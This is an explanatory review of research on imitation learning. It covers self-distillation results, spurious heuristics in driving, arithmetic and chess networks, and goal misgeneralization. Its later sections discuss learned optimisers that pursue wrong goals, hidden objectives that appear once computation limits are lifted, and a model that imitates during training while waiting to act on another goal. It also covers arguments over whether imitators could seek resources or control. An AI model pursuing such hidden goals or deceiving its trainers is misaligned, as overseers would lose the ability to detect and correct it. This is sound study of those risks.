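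In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) compared what such a teacher can do with what its student learns, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On problems it had failed in twelve attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model solved none in four more attempts without help, and 58.6% with the solution. But across all three sizes, a third of the confirmed improvements on such problems closely reproduced the supplied text, and fewer than half contained a complete argument of their own.

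The solution also didn't reliably help the teacher detect a student's mistakes. When Qiu and Agarwal showed the teacher the beginning of a response that contained an error, the teacher flagged the error in only 13% to 25.5% of cases. A chess engine that has searched a position can evaluate the bad moves as well as the good one, but a worked solution normally shows only the path that succeeded.

### Other causes of the damage

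On-policy self-distillation trains the student on its own responses rather than on the teacher's text. The teacher scores each response token by token, as in other on-policy distillation, but here only the teacher has seen the solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes the original version, in which the response stops after 1,024 tokens and the teacher never changes.

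Kim and colleagues also found that, with the full solution, the method lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Three later studies suggest that the teacher's style of reasoning often affects the result more than the solution does.

Qwen3 models can run with or without a separate block for long reasoning. Qiu and Agarwal obtained their largest gains when the teacher used this thinking mode and the student didn't. But in that arrangement, students did better when the teacher was given only the problem than when it was also given the solution, by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points for the three sizes. The 1.4-point difference could be due to chance.

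*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tried every combination of modes with the same three models. The table gives average scores on four mathematics contests, with each student tested in the mode it trained in. All the teachers saw the solution.

| Student | Teacher | Before | After | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Thinking | 53.5% | 50.7% | +18% |
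| Thinking | Not thinking | 53.5% | 36.6% | −26% |
| Not thinking | Thinking | 15.8% | 19.6% | +155% |
| Not thinking | Not thinking | 15.8% | 15.2% | +144% |

In the second row, as in Kim and colleagues' result, responses became shorter and scores fell a lot, but here the student copied a teacher that doesn't use long reasoning. In the first row, scores fell slightly even though responses became longer, so a loss of computing steps can't easily explain that drop. When Li and colleagues took the solution away from a thinking teacher whose student trained without thinking, the student's average score changed only from 56.2% to 55.4%. The student was now tested in thinking mode.

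Differences this small are hard to interpret. Robert and Qader note that repeated runs of one model on an AIME contest, which has only thirty questions, can differ by fifteen points. Averaging over several samples reduces this noise. The drop from 54.8% to 20.2% is much larger than that variation, and the same model did much worse on three other tests.

*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that giving a mathematics teacher a reference solution barely changed its token probabilities when it scored a student's response. This may explain why the solution mattered so much when Kim and colleagues trained on text the teacher wrote, and often so little when the teacher only scored text. A teacher that writes can take a short route from the start, but one that scores has to continue from what the student has already written.

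Overfitting is another possible cause. Adhinarta and colleagues split a set of programming problems in half and trained three models on one half. The teacher saw a successful attempt and feedback from running the code. On the other half, self-distillation lowered the models' scores by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while GRPO raised them by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6. On the training problems, self-distillation raised scores by around 20 points, and the models wrote fewer different solutions to each problem than after GRPO.

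Kim and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the variety of the training problems. Self-distillation works well in chemistry, where the training set has only six main types of question, and they suggest that a model needs to express doubt less often on familiar problems. Adhinarta and colleagues found that such gains can be narrow. After self-distillation on chemistry questions, an 8-billion-parameter model's chemistry score rose from 41.3% to 77.7%, but its average score in biology, physics, materials science and tool use fell by 16.6 points. With GRPO, the chemistry score reached only 68.9%, but the average in the other four areas rose by 1.6 points.

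## Whether the imitator relies on spurious heuristics

A learner that can't do its demonstrator's whole computation has to use a simpler method, which may still be reasonable. For example, a chess network that can look three moves ahead but not six is using an approximation. It solves most short puzzles, and its score falls gradually as the puzzles get longer.

Suppose that every worksheet in a multiplication dataset lists its questions in order of increasing answer. A learner could use a question's place on the page to guess the size of the product. This heuristic is spurious because it depends on how the dataset happens to order its questions. It fails on shuffled worksheets, even when the questions are easy.

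An experimenter can tell an approximation from a spurious heuristic by making the questions harder without changing the suspected cue, and then changing the cue while keeping the difficulty the same. The first change mainly hurts an approximation, and the second mainly hurts a spurious heuristic.

### Same number of steps, different surface

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, ran a test of this kind. They trained 12-layer transformers on chains of arithmetic such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b" and had them give the value of c without written working. (The arithmetic used remainders after division by 23, which kept every number to one token.)

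One network always received the steps in the order of calculation. It solved every problem of up to five steps, the most in its training data, as well as 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones. Its accuracy fell gradually as the problems got harder, as we would expect from an approximation.

Another network, trained on the same chains with the steps shuffled, learned instead to ignore the variables and add up the numbers with their printed signs. In the example above, this gives the right answer, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. The method stops working if a step subtracts a variable, as in b = 3 − a. The table shows this network's accuracy on test problems with the steps in order.

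| Variables subtracted | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step problems | 100% | 83% | 35% |
| Five-step problems | 92% | 20% | 4% |

The ordered network's accuracy hardly depended on how many variables were subtracted, even on seven-step problems. So problems with many subtracted variables aren't especially hard for a network that works through the steps.

The shuffled network's shortcut failed on most of the long problems in its training data. After the first step of each problem, a quarter of the steps subtracted a variable, so only 32% of five-step problems (0.75⁴) had no such step. The network presumably kept the shortcut because training hadn't produced a better rule.

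Large language models from 2024 had the same weakness when they answered without writing out their working. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two of the steps subtracted a variable. It was more accurate on nine-step problems that didn't subtract any variables.

That comparison makes the shortcut look slightly worse than it is. Numbers with known signs can be added in any order, so a nine-step chain of this kind needs fewer sequential steps than its length suggests. But subtracting a variable flips the sign of everything before it, and the network has to track these flips. Some of GPT-4o's failures may therefore reflect a real limit on serial computation.

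### Braking because the brake light is on

The best-known spurious heuristic in imitation learning can arise even when the demonstrator used no more computation than the learner. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two identical networks that learn to drive from recordings of an expert. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, while the other sees only the road. Both fit the recordings well, but the network that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, and it drives badly.

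Suppose the expert brakes for 20 video frames at a time, with 180 frames of normal driving in between. The expert's previous action matches the next one in 198 of every 200 frames. A learner that repeats the previous action is therefore right 99% of the time on the recordings, but on the road it never starts to brake.

When the learner drives, the brake indicator light reflects its own braking, not the expert's. Treating the light as a reason to brake is similar to the error in Ortega and colleagues' game with the prize and the frog, where a model treats its own choice as evidence of what an expert knew. De Haan and colleagues test for the error by switching the light on or off by hand and watching what the expert does. The expert ignores the light, so a learner that responds to it has the wrong rule.

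"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" demonstrated reliance on a spurious cue in five simulated tasks by adding the previous action to the learner's input, for example as a small number in the corner of an Atari screen. Learners with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as learners without it, or never did. In Pong, the extra information lowered the loss on new demonstrations but also lowered the game score.

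De Haan and colleagues also reprint an earlier result from a realistic driving simulator, where only one of two learners received the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on new demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but all three driving measures agree. Anyone who chose between the drivers by testing them on more of the expert's recordings would have picked the worse one.

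*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes repeating the previous action as a widespread form of causal confusion in learners that see past observations. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls this latching in the brake-light case.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) adds the inertia problem, in which a driving policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. It describes the whole family of such problems as a persistent hazard, since the known remedies either work only in one specific case or require burdensome queries to the expert. It also notes that the cause is disputed, as one earlier study attributed the problem to covariate shift, in which the learner's own actions lead it into situations the recordings don't cover.

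More data can't always stop an imitator from relying on a spurious heuristic. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a robot system in which an existing policy proposes an action, a human operator corrects it, and a second network learns the correction, which equals the operator's action minus the proposed one. Since the second network receives the proposed action as input, it can reproduce the subtracted part of its target exactly by copying, without learning anything about the operator.

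### What a cue is worth to a limited learner

A computation gap gives the learner another reason to use such cues. Let g(X) be everything a network manages to work out about a question X, Y the demonstrator's answer and C some accidental cue. The lowest possible log loss is H(Y|g(X)) without the cue and H(Y|g(X), C) with it. The difference between them,

I(Y; C | g(X)),

is the information that the cue adds to what the network has already worked out. If the network can work out the whole answer, the cue is worth nothing. If it can't, any cue that correlates with the missing part will lower the loss.

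The learner that can work out every digit of 92,996 except the middle one has a loss of 2.30 on such questions. Suppose that 90% of the questions with an even middle digit come from one website and 90% of those with an odd middle digit come from another. The learner can lower its loss to 1.93 by using the website as a cue. If the website and the digit are unrelated in later questions, its loss rises to 2.81, which is worse than the 2.30 it would have had by ignoring the website. A learner that can do all the carries has a loss of zero with or without the cue.

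This argument covers only the best policy a learner could reach. A network may learn the cue before the true rule, and learning the rule would then improve its predictions only slightly, as in the brake-light example. To test the gap's effect directly, one could plant the same cue in the training data of shallow and deep networks and compare how much each relies on it.

### Counting instead of keeping track

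Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) come fairly close to such a test in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to imitate 19 automata, simple machines that update a state after every symbol they read. The transformers read 100 symbols at once and had to give the state after each. In the paper, a "shortcut" is a method that needs far fewer layers than there are symbols. It can be exactly right, so it isn't necessarily a spurious heuristic.

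For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new random sequences. But on parity, accuracy fell when the share of 1s moved away from one half, probably because the network counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is odd or even. In 100 random bits, the count lies between 35 and 65 in 99.8% of cases, so a count of 20 almost never occurred in training. If so, the network uses a valid method, and its lookup table has gaps only because some counts were rare in the training data.

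Accuracy also fell on sequences longer than those in training. A recurrent network, which updates its state one symbol at a time, stayed perfect in both tests, and a transformer that wrote out the states one by one and gave more weight to recent positions did too. All these networks were trained on the state after every symbol, so writing the states out mainly gave the transformer more serial computation. This is fairly good evidence that closing a computation gap can remove a brittle rule, although the extra weight on recent positions may have helped too.

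### Multiplication reconsidered

In 2023, failures at multiplication seemed to show that transformers rely on shallow patterns whenever a task has many steps. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when it was trained to write out the steps. Training for sixty passes through the question-and-answer data, which cost $50,000, did not help.

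To predict which parts of an answer a model would get right, Dziri and colleagues measured how much some of the input digits X reveal about an output digit Y:

[H(Y) − H(Y|X)] / H(Y).

The ratio is 1 when X determines Y. The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their product, and their first digits predict its first digit well. Models got these digits right in otherwise wrong answers. Dziri and colleagues describe the first-digit pattern as spurious, but both patterns are better examples of an incomplete method than of reliance on an accidental correlation, because the first-digit pattern gives a fair estimate for any numbers and the last-digit rule is always true.

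The evidence for pattern matching is stronger. Training examples that contained the same partial calculations partly explained the models' correct answers, which suggests that the models were reusing fragments they had seen.

Later work makes the failure look less fundamental. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, a network trained only on answers to four-digit multiplications quickly learned the first digit and the last two. It eventually learned the third from the end, but never the four between. A two-layer network trained by Deng and colleagues' method of gradually removing the written steps got every product right. Its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at different positions, and its second layer retrieved the results needed. Ordinary training had therefore got stuck at the partial rules.

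The paper attributes the difficulty to the many distant digits that affect each middle digit. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disagrees, because each step of long multiplication on paper involves only two digits and a carry. It attributes the difficulty to how the computation is laid out for the network.

### Many small rules for one subtraction

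In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the rules inside four language models with no special training in arithmetic. They used *activation patching*, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the corresponding part from a different input and measures how the output changes. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons in each layer, were enough to produce nearly all of the model's arithmetic.

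Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even operand or a certain remainder. Each has a small effect, but together they make 158 the top answer. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on questions where that rule applied, which had been about 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points.

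More rules applied to the questions the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its errors didn't come from a shortage of rules. But on the questions it got wrong, the rules together gave the right answer less support.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with a real algorithm. But the rules are true statements about numbers, and a few of them together can determine an answer. For example, 158 is the only number from 155 to 164 that ends in 8. Each neuron applies its rule imperfectly, though, so the errors are closer to those of an approximation.

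More recent studies support this milder reading. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate groups of neurons for the hundreds, tens and units across models that tokenize numbers differently. It concludes that models do arithmetic through a structured process, not just heuristics. It also cites a finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates a sum's rough size along one pathway and works out the last digit along another.

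*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the same problems written in symbols, words and code. The heuristic neurons mostly kept their roles across formats, though less consistently for division. If their rules depended on incidental features of the notation, they would have changed with the format.

In other tasks, the rules may be more misleading. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests whether the correct method or simpler rules better explain how models compare two quantities, and concludes that models use heuristics specific to numbers and to units. Comparing only the numbers, for example, would give the wrong answer that 900 grams is heavier than 2 kilograms.

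### Unusual chess positions

Chess networks can also encounter positions unlike any in their training data. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's best moves. They first removed from the training data every position that only pawn promotion can produce, such as one with three white queens.

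The network solved 54.7% of puzzles of the removed kind, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. In puzzles of the removed kind, 99.6% of its moves were legal. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were still legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. The rules of movement it had learned carried over almost completely, but the quality of its moves depended on how strange the position was.

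The network also played less well at chess variants. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third at standard chess, fifth at Fischer random chess and last at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. Against opponents on Lichess, the drop for Fischer random chess was small. The network's rating was better than 49% of players' at standard chess and 43% at Fischer random chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also lose the benefit of memorised openings when the pieces start in a different order, whereas Stockfish searches as usual.

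### Future moves inside Leela

A chess network could play well using only rules about the current position, such as "attack two pieces at once". In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found evidence that at least one network also looks ahead. They studied a 15-layer Leela network that had learned to predict the results of searches by an earlier version, so it was imitating a demonstrator that used more computation than it did. They ran it without search on 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network couldn't.

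Each puzzle has a best line: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. Leela handles each square of the board as a token, so the researchers could patch one square at a time, using activations from a slightly altered position. They paid particular attention to the square where the player's second move would land. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Even the most influential of the 61 other squares had an average effect of only 0.55. (This comparison leaves out the square of the first move and the altered square.)

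The network also has a component that often carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. Setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, cut the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple program that read the network's activations identified the player's second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of program on a network with random weights.

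This is strong evidence that the network considers future moves in hard puzzles. It doesn't show that the network compares several lines, as a search does, or that it looks ahead in quiet positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the finding to the player's third and fourth moves and reports signs that the network considers alternative lines. The signal for the fourth move is weak, and the results depend heavily on the type of puzzle. A limit at about this depth would be consistent with searchless networks getting worse at longer mates.

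### Winning moves that the last layers override

The network may find a winning move and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) examined the same Leela network with the *logit lens*, which feeds a middle layer's activations to the network's output stage to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the solution was the top choice at some middle layer but not at the final output. Of these "forgotten" puzzles, 57% involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the puzzles the network solved.

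The researchers then collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles that were hard for a weaker network and whose later moves Leela could find once given the first. In 68% of them, Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that is neither a check nor a capture. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed similar but somewhat smaller effects on these puzzles, so the look-ahead seemed to be working.

The early layers tend to favour captures and checks, which are often the solutions to puzzles, so a middle layer might sometimes rank the right move first by luck. To test for this, Sandmann and colleagues took puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the solution still ranked first one layer before the end. When they cut the single connection that Jenner and colleagues had identified, the solution no longer ranked first in 30% of these puzzles. The ranking depended on look-ahead in at least those cases,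 and in the rest the information may have travelled by another route.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. They tested this by *steering*, adding a fixed vector to the network's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. Their most effective vector made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. Applied just before the last layer, it recovered 71.7% of the filtered set of forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved.

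This supports their explanation, but with the same vector the network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Some of the improvement therefore did not come from recovering forgotten solutions. Aggressive play helps solve puzzles, so a more aggressive network will solve more of them.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute Leela's failure on the forgotten puzzles to the network, not to its training target. Leela learns to match a search rather than to solve puzzles, so they checked every forgotten puzzle with the kind of search that produces its training data. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. They suggest that the network learned a preference for safety that suits most positions and applied it to puzzles where it is wrong.

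That preference is still useful overall. The network is rated 2,268, but only 1,670 if it stops one layer early. Removing the override altogether could make the network play worse, just as training on puzzles made Miłosz and colleagues' network weaker in real games.

The Leela studies are compatible with each other. By imitating a search, the network acquired some ability to look ahead, but general habits can still determine which move it plays. Those habits may not be spurious. Suppose that when the middle layers favour a sacrifice, a full search chooses it only 30% of the time and otherwise chooses a quiet move, and the network can't distinguish these cases. Log loss then trains it to give the sacrifice a probability of 30%. If it always plays its most probable move, it will play the quiet move even when the sacrifice wins.

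This would be policy averaging caused by a computation gap. The search's strong preference for the solution doesn't rule this out, because the network learns an average over all the positions it can't tell apart. Another result also fits. When the network evaluated the position after each move, it rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of the forgotten puzzles, so an extra pass per move was usually enough to correct the mistake. A more direct test would be to count how often a search rejects a sacrifice that the middle layers favour in ordinary positions.

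## Whether the imitator acquires the wrong goal

A learner that relies on a spurious heuristic usually performs badly once conditions change. But a system can also keep its skill in new conditions and use it for something its developers didn't intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the title term for cases where a learned program competently pursues an undesired goal that led to good results in training but leads to bad results in new situations.

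The standard example comes from the video game CoinRun, in which an agent earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

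In another of their games, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, as if collecting keys had become a goal in itself.

These agents learned from rewards rather than demonstrations. But recordings of a good CoinRun player on the same levels would be just as ambiguous, because a player who wants the coin presses the same buttons as one who wants to reach the right-hand wall.

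### Krueger's argument

Krueger, who also worked on the CoinRun study, had argued earlier that imitation could produce a wrong goal even if the demonstrator's goal was fine. The argument in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a flexible model with a preference for simple explanations learns to imitate a person's decisions, it should end up with a good approximation of the process behind them, which involves planning.
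2. It probably won't learn exactly the right process.
3. So imitation might produce a system that plans for the wrong ends. Such a system would probably seek things that help with almost any end, such as resources, and could be dangerous.

Krueger's example is a person who plans only a limited number of steps ahead, or who has a *bounded utility function*, meaning that beyond some point more of a good thing adds almost no value. Someone who wants enough money to retire, for instance, can stop earning once they have it. A model imitating such a person might infer a planner without these limits. The argument applies to any process that resembles planning over a long horizon, whether or not the demonstrator is human.

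Krueger also lists three objections. The person may have known things that the model doesn't, in which case the model's solution may look very different. The model's mistakes may be relatively harmless. And developers could choose a type of model that can't plan. A network with few layers may already be one, although developers normally choose depth for other reasons.

Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in the Leela chess network, which is some evidence for the first premise, though looking ahead is only one part of planning.

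### Optimisers that arise in training

Krueger later summarised the post as an argument that imitating a planner is especially likely to produce a *mesa-optimiser*. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term for a learned model that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on some internal objective. Training selects the model for its outputs, so the internal objective only has to produce good outputs on the training data. If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that learned to find doors and one that learned to find red things will behave identically until they encounter a blue door.

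Hubinger and colleagues mostly discuss reinforcement learning, but some of their reasons to expect learned optimisers apply to imitation too. For example, a general method for solving mazes can be shorter to describe than a list of turns for one long maze. A model may also need something like human judgement to predict people, including motives for choosing one option over another.

They offer a toy model of when training would produce such a search. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a total of P units of optimisation to spend, and it costs f(x) of them to build a network that can do x units for itself in each situation. The rest goes into ready-made rules and has to cover all N situations, so the total per situation is

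(P − f(x))/N + x.

If P = 10,000, N = 100 and f(x) = x², for example, the best x is 50, which gives each situation 75 units from ready-made rules and 50 from the network's own search. A network with room for only 20 units of search gets 96 from rules and 20 from search. It relies much more on rules, but its total falls only from 125 units to 116.

This suggests that a computation gap makes a learned optimiser less likely. But Hubinger and colleagues argue that pressure to save computation also makes any optimiser that does arise more likely to have a substitute goal. Working out from scratch how each action serves a distant goal takes a lot of computation, and the optimiser can avoid most of it by pursuing a nearer goal that usually leads to the distant one. In their example, people evolved a dislike of pain, so a child doesn't have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance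 of reproducing twenty years later.

### A maze with a fountain

Suppose a demonstrator program solves mazes by searching every route on a map. The training mazes differ, but in all of them the exit is 20 junctions from the start, each junction offers two ways to go, and a fountain marks the tenth junction on the correct route. The learner gets the same map but can search only ten junctions ahead, so it can check about a thousand routes (2¹⁰), while the demonstrator checks about a million (2²⁰). All the wrong turnings continue for more than ten junctions, so the learner can't rule them out early.

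A learner that heads only for the exit can't find it on the map until it is halfway there. It has to guess the first ten turns, so its log loss is 10 ln 2, or 6.9 nats per maze. A learner that heads for the fountain and then for the exit predicts every turn correctly and has a loss of zero. Training therefore favours going to the fountain first. A learner that could look 20 junctions ahead would have zero loss with either goal.

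The correct routes might also happen to follow wide corridors, and then a learner could copy them by habitually taking wide corridors, without heading for anything. To find out what a learner has acquired, we could move the fountain to a dead end six junctions from the start, in the opposite direction from the exit, and make the corridor widths random. We could also let the learner look 40 junctions ahead.

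| What the learner acquired | After the fountain moves | With the longer search as well |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for the exit | Guesses its turns and usually gets lost | Reaches the exit in 20 junctions |
| Heads for the fountain, then the exit | Goes to the fountain, then gets lost | Goes to the fountain and back, and reaches the exit after 32 |
| Follows wide corridors | Follows them wherever they lead | No change, because it has no goal to search for |

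The second learner has a mildly wrong goal. A learner whose only goal was to reach the fountain would fit the recordings badly, because the recordings continue to the exit and training penalises every wrong turn along the way. Imitation therefore rules out some wrong goals that a single reward at the end might not.

The learner's shorter search also limits the harm. If the fountain is 25 junctions away, a learner that can look only ten ahead won't find it on the map, but one with the longer search will go there before turning back for the exit. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the general point that a better model of what its actions lead to usually makes a planner more reliable, but also makes a planner with the wrong objective better at pursuing it.

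### A limit that hides the goal

A computation gap can also hide the unlimited horizon in Krueger's example. Suppose a person cares only about the next ten steps and must choose between a prize of 3 that is five steps away and a prize of 10 that is fifteen steps away. The person takes the 3. A learner that can look only ten steps ahead takes it too, even if its objective has no time limit, because it never finds the larger prize.

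Training on the recordings therefore does not correct the unlimited objective. If developers later let the same learner look 20 steps ahead without retraining it, it will take the 10. A learner that could look 20 steps ahead from the start would have wrongly predicted the 10 during training, and training on the recordings would have corrected it.

Hubinger and colleagues call this *suboptimality alignment*. A system with the wrong goal behaves well because of some limitation, and stops behaving well when the limitation goes away. So while the learner stays weak, a computation gap makes the outcome Krueger fears less likely, because a network that can't calculate far ahead can't act on a distant goal. But the gap also makes a wrong goal harder to detect and to remove through training.

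### Experiments that come close

No published experiment seems to have trained imitators with different amounts of computation on the same planner's output and then tested which goals they pursue in new conditions. Some studies come close, but none distinguishes a wrong goal from a lack of skill.

Mészáros and colleagues trained a network only on ordinary chess, then tested it on the variant Horde. White has no king in Horde, so Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. A network that could pursue only checkmate would have nothing to aim for as Black.

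The network won 31 of its 250 games as White. The paper's text gives 76 wins out of 250 as Black, but its results table implies that 76 is the total for both colours, with 45 wins as Black. Mészáros and colleagues infer from its better results as Black that it adapted to the new aim. But according to the same table, all six players won more often as Black, and Black won 58% of all games. Capturing pieces is also useful in ordinary chess, so a network that had copied this subgoal would seem to adapt without changing its aim. The network's poor results could equally come from the unfamiliar boards.

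Sandmann and colleagues found a preference for safe moves in the Leela network. This preference might also be a copied subgoal, but policy averaging could explain it too.

Route-finding is closer to the maze example. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to predict the turns of taxi rides through Manhattan, given the start and the destination. Some of the models trained on shortest routes that an algorithm had computed on a map of 4,580 intersections, so they imitated a planner. These models usually found the shortest route, but their performance fell sharply when the researchers forced them to make detours.

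Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside one of these models to find out why. The model had learned from random walks instead of shortest routes, so it had no planner to imitate. It contained an accurate map and a "goal compass", a set of activations that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed the compass, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

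In the detour test, three quarters of the time, a program replaced the model's choice with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. The model then attempted an illegal turn in 25.6% of rides. Beckmann and colleagues trace these failures to the model losing track of its position, so in this model the detours exposed a failure of skill. Nobody has done the same analysis of the models that copied shortest routes, which would be more likely to have copied a subgoal.

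The model's activations also contain a single direction that controls how directly it heads for its destination. Adjusting this direction made the model wander like the recorded walks or take something close to the shortest route. An imitator can therefore contain a component that makes it more goal-directed than its demonstrations when strengthened. Here the goal was still the right one, because the input names the destination.

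### Adding search to an imitator

The effect of adding a search to an imitator depends on where the search gets its goal. In Go and chess, the goal comes from the rules, which determine who has won. If a programmer similarly makes the exit the goal of a maze search, the fountain-seeking learner can still guide it. The search will try routes past the fountain first, but will drop them once it finds a shorter way out.

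A good imitator can make up for a badly chosen goal. In *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine, 2018), a simulated car planned routes that reached a specified goal and resembled an expert's driving. This method substantially outperformed six imitation methods and a planner, and it coped with goals on the wrong side of the road.

The search can also get its goal from the demonstrations. In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025), a program learned an objective from four recorded routes that all started within a small square. In tests from starting points across an area 40 metres wide, a planner that looked at most 3 metres ahead succeeded from many more points than an imitator without a planner. Because it looked such a short distance ahead, the planner must have relied on the learned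 objective to guide it from places far outside the recordings. The result is encouraging for a simple goal, but the tests didn't involve a misleading landmark.

The risk is greatest if the learner has an internal goal and the developers add computation without knowing what that goal is. *Universal Planning Networks* (2018) describes imitators with a built-in planner that worked better when the researchers gave it more steps at test time than it normally had. If such a planner had learned to visit the fountain first, the extra steps would have helped it do that too.

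### Cohen and Hutter's reply

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject the argument that imitating people could lead to human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would accept human extinction. A system that took control and accepted extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person and easy to distinguish from one, but training pushes an imitator to be hard to distinguish. Cohen and Hutter ask anyone who expects training to produce such a system to justify every step carefully.

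They restate Krueger's argument as the claim that "achieve X optimally" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations will choose it. They answer that the explanation also has to fit the data. People don't seize control of the world to make sure a paper turns out well, even when they agonise over its wording for hours. A model that treats people as optimal planners in some contexts and as ordinary people in the rest is more complicated than one that always treats them as ordinary people.

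Some invented numbers show how strong this answer is. Suppose describing the limits on human planning takes 50 extra bits. A learner that weighs explanations by their length starts out favouring the unlimited planner by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. If each recorded action is five times as probable under the human model as under the unlimited planner, then after 100 actions the evidence favours the human model by a factor of 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰.

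Cohen and Hutter also respond to Yudkowsky's remark that anything able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. They agree that an imitator might contain a planning subroutine, but the subroutine would need a goal and a set of available actions, and its output would go to the rest of the imitator. For example, a subroutine that works out how a person would order computers by email, to help predict that person's next sentence, does not send any emails.

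A learned optimiser could also imitate people during training while it waits for a chance to act on another goal. Hubinger and colleagues raise this possibility, but their examples come from reinforcement learning, as Cohen and Hutter note. Cohen and Hutter argue that the optimiser would do nothing useful in training except approve the output of the part that predicts people, so training should replace it with something that always approves. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. The argument is stronger when the learner has less computation than the demonstrators, because a network with too few layers benefits more from reusing those the optimiser occupies.

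### Where the reply is weakest

Cohen and Hutter defend advanced imitators, which they expect to imitate people well. They argue that training will replace a wrong explanation with the right one if the two differ only slightly. In the example with two prizes it won't, because the wrong objective never leads to a wrong prediction while the learner can look only ten steps ahead. Their defense still applies to that learner as long as nobody gives it more computation. If someone does, more training on recordings of similar choices should correct the objective, but the correction has to come before the learner does any damage.

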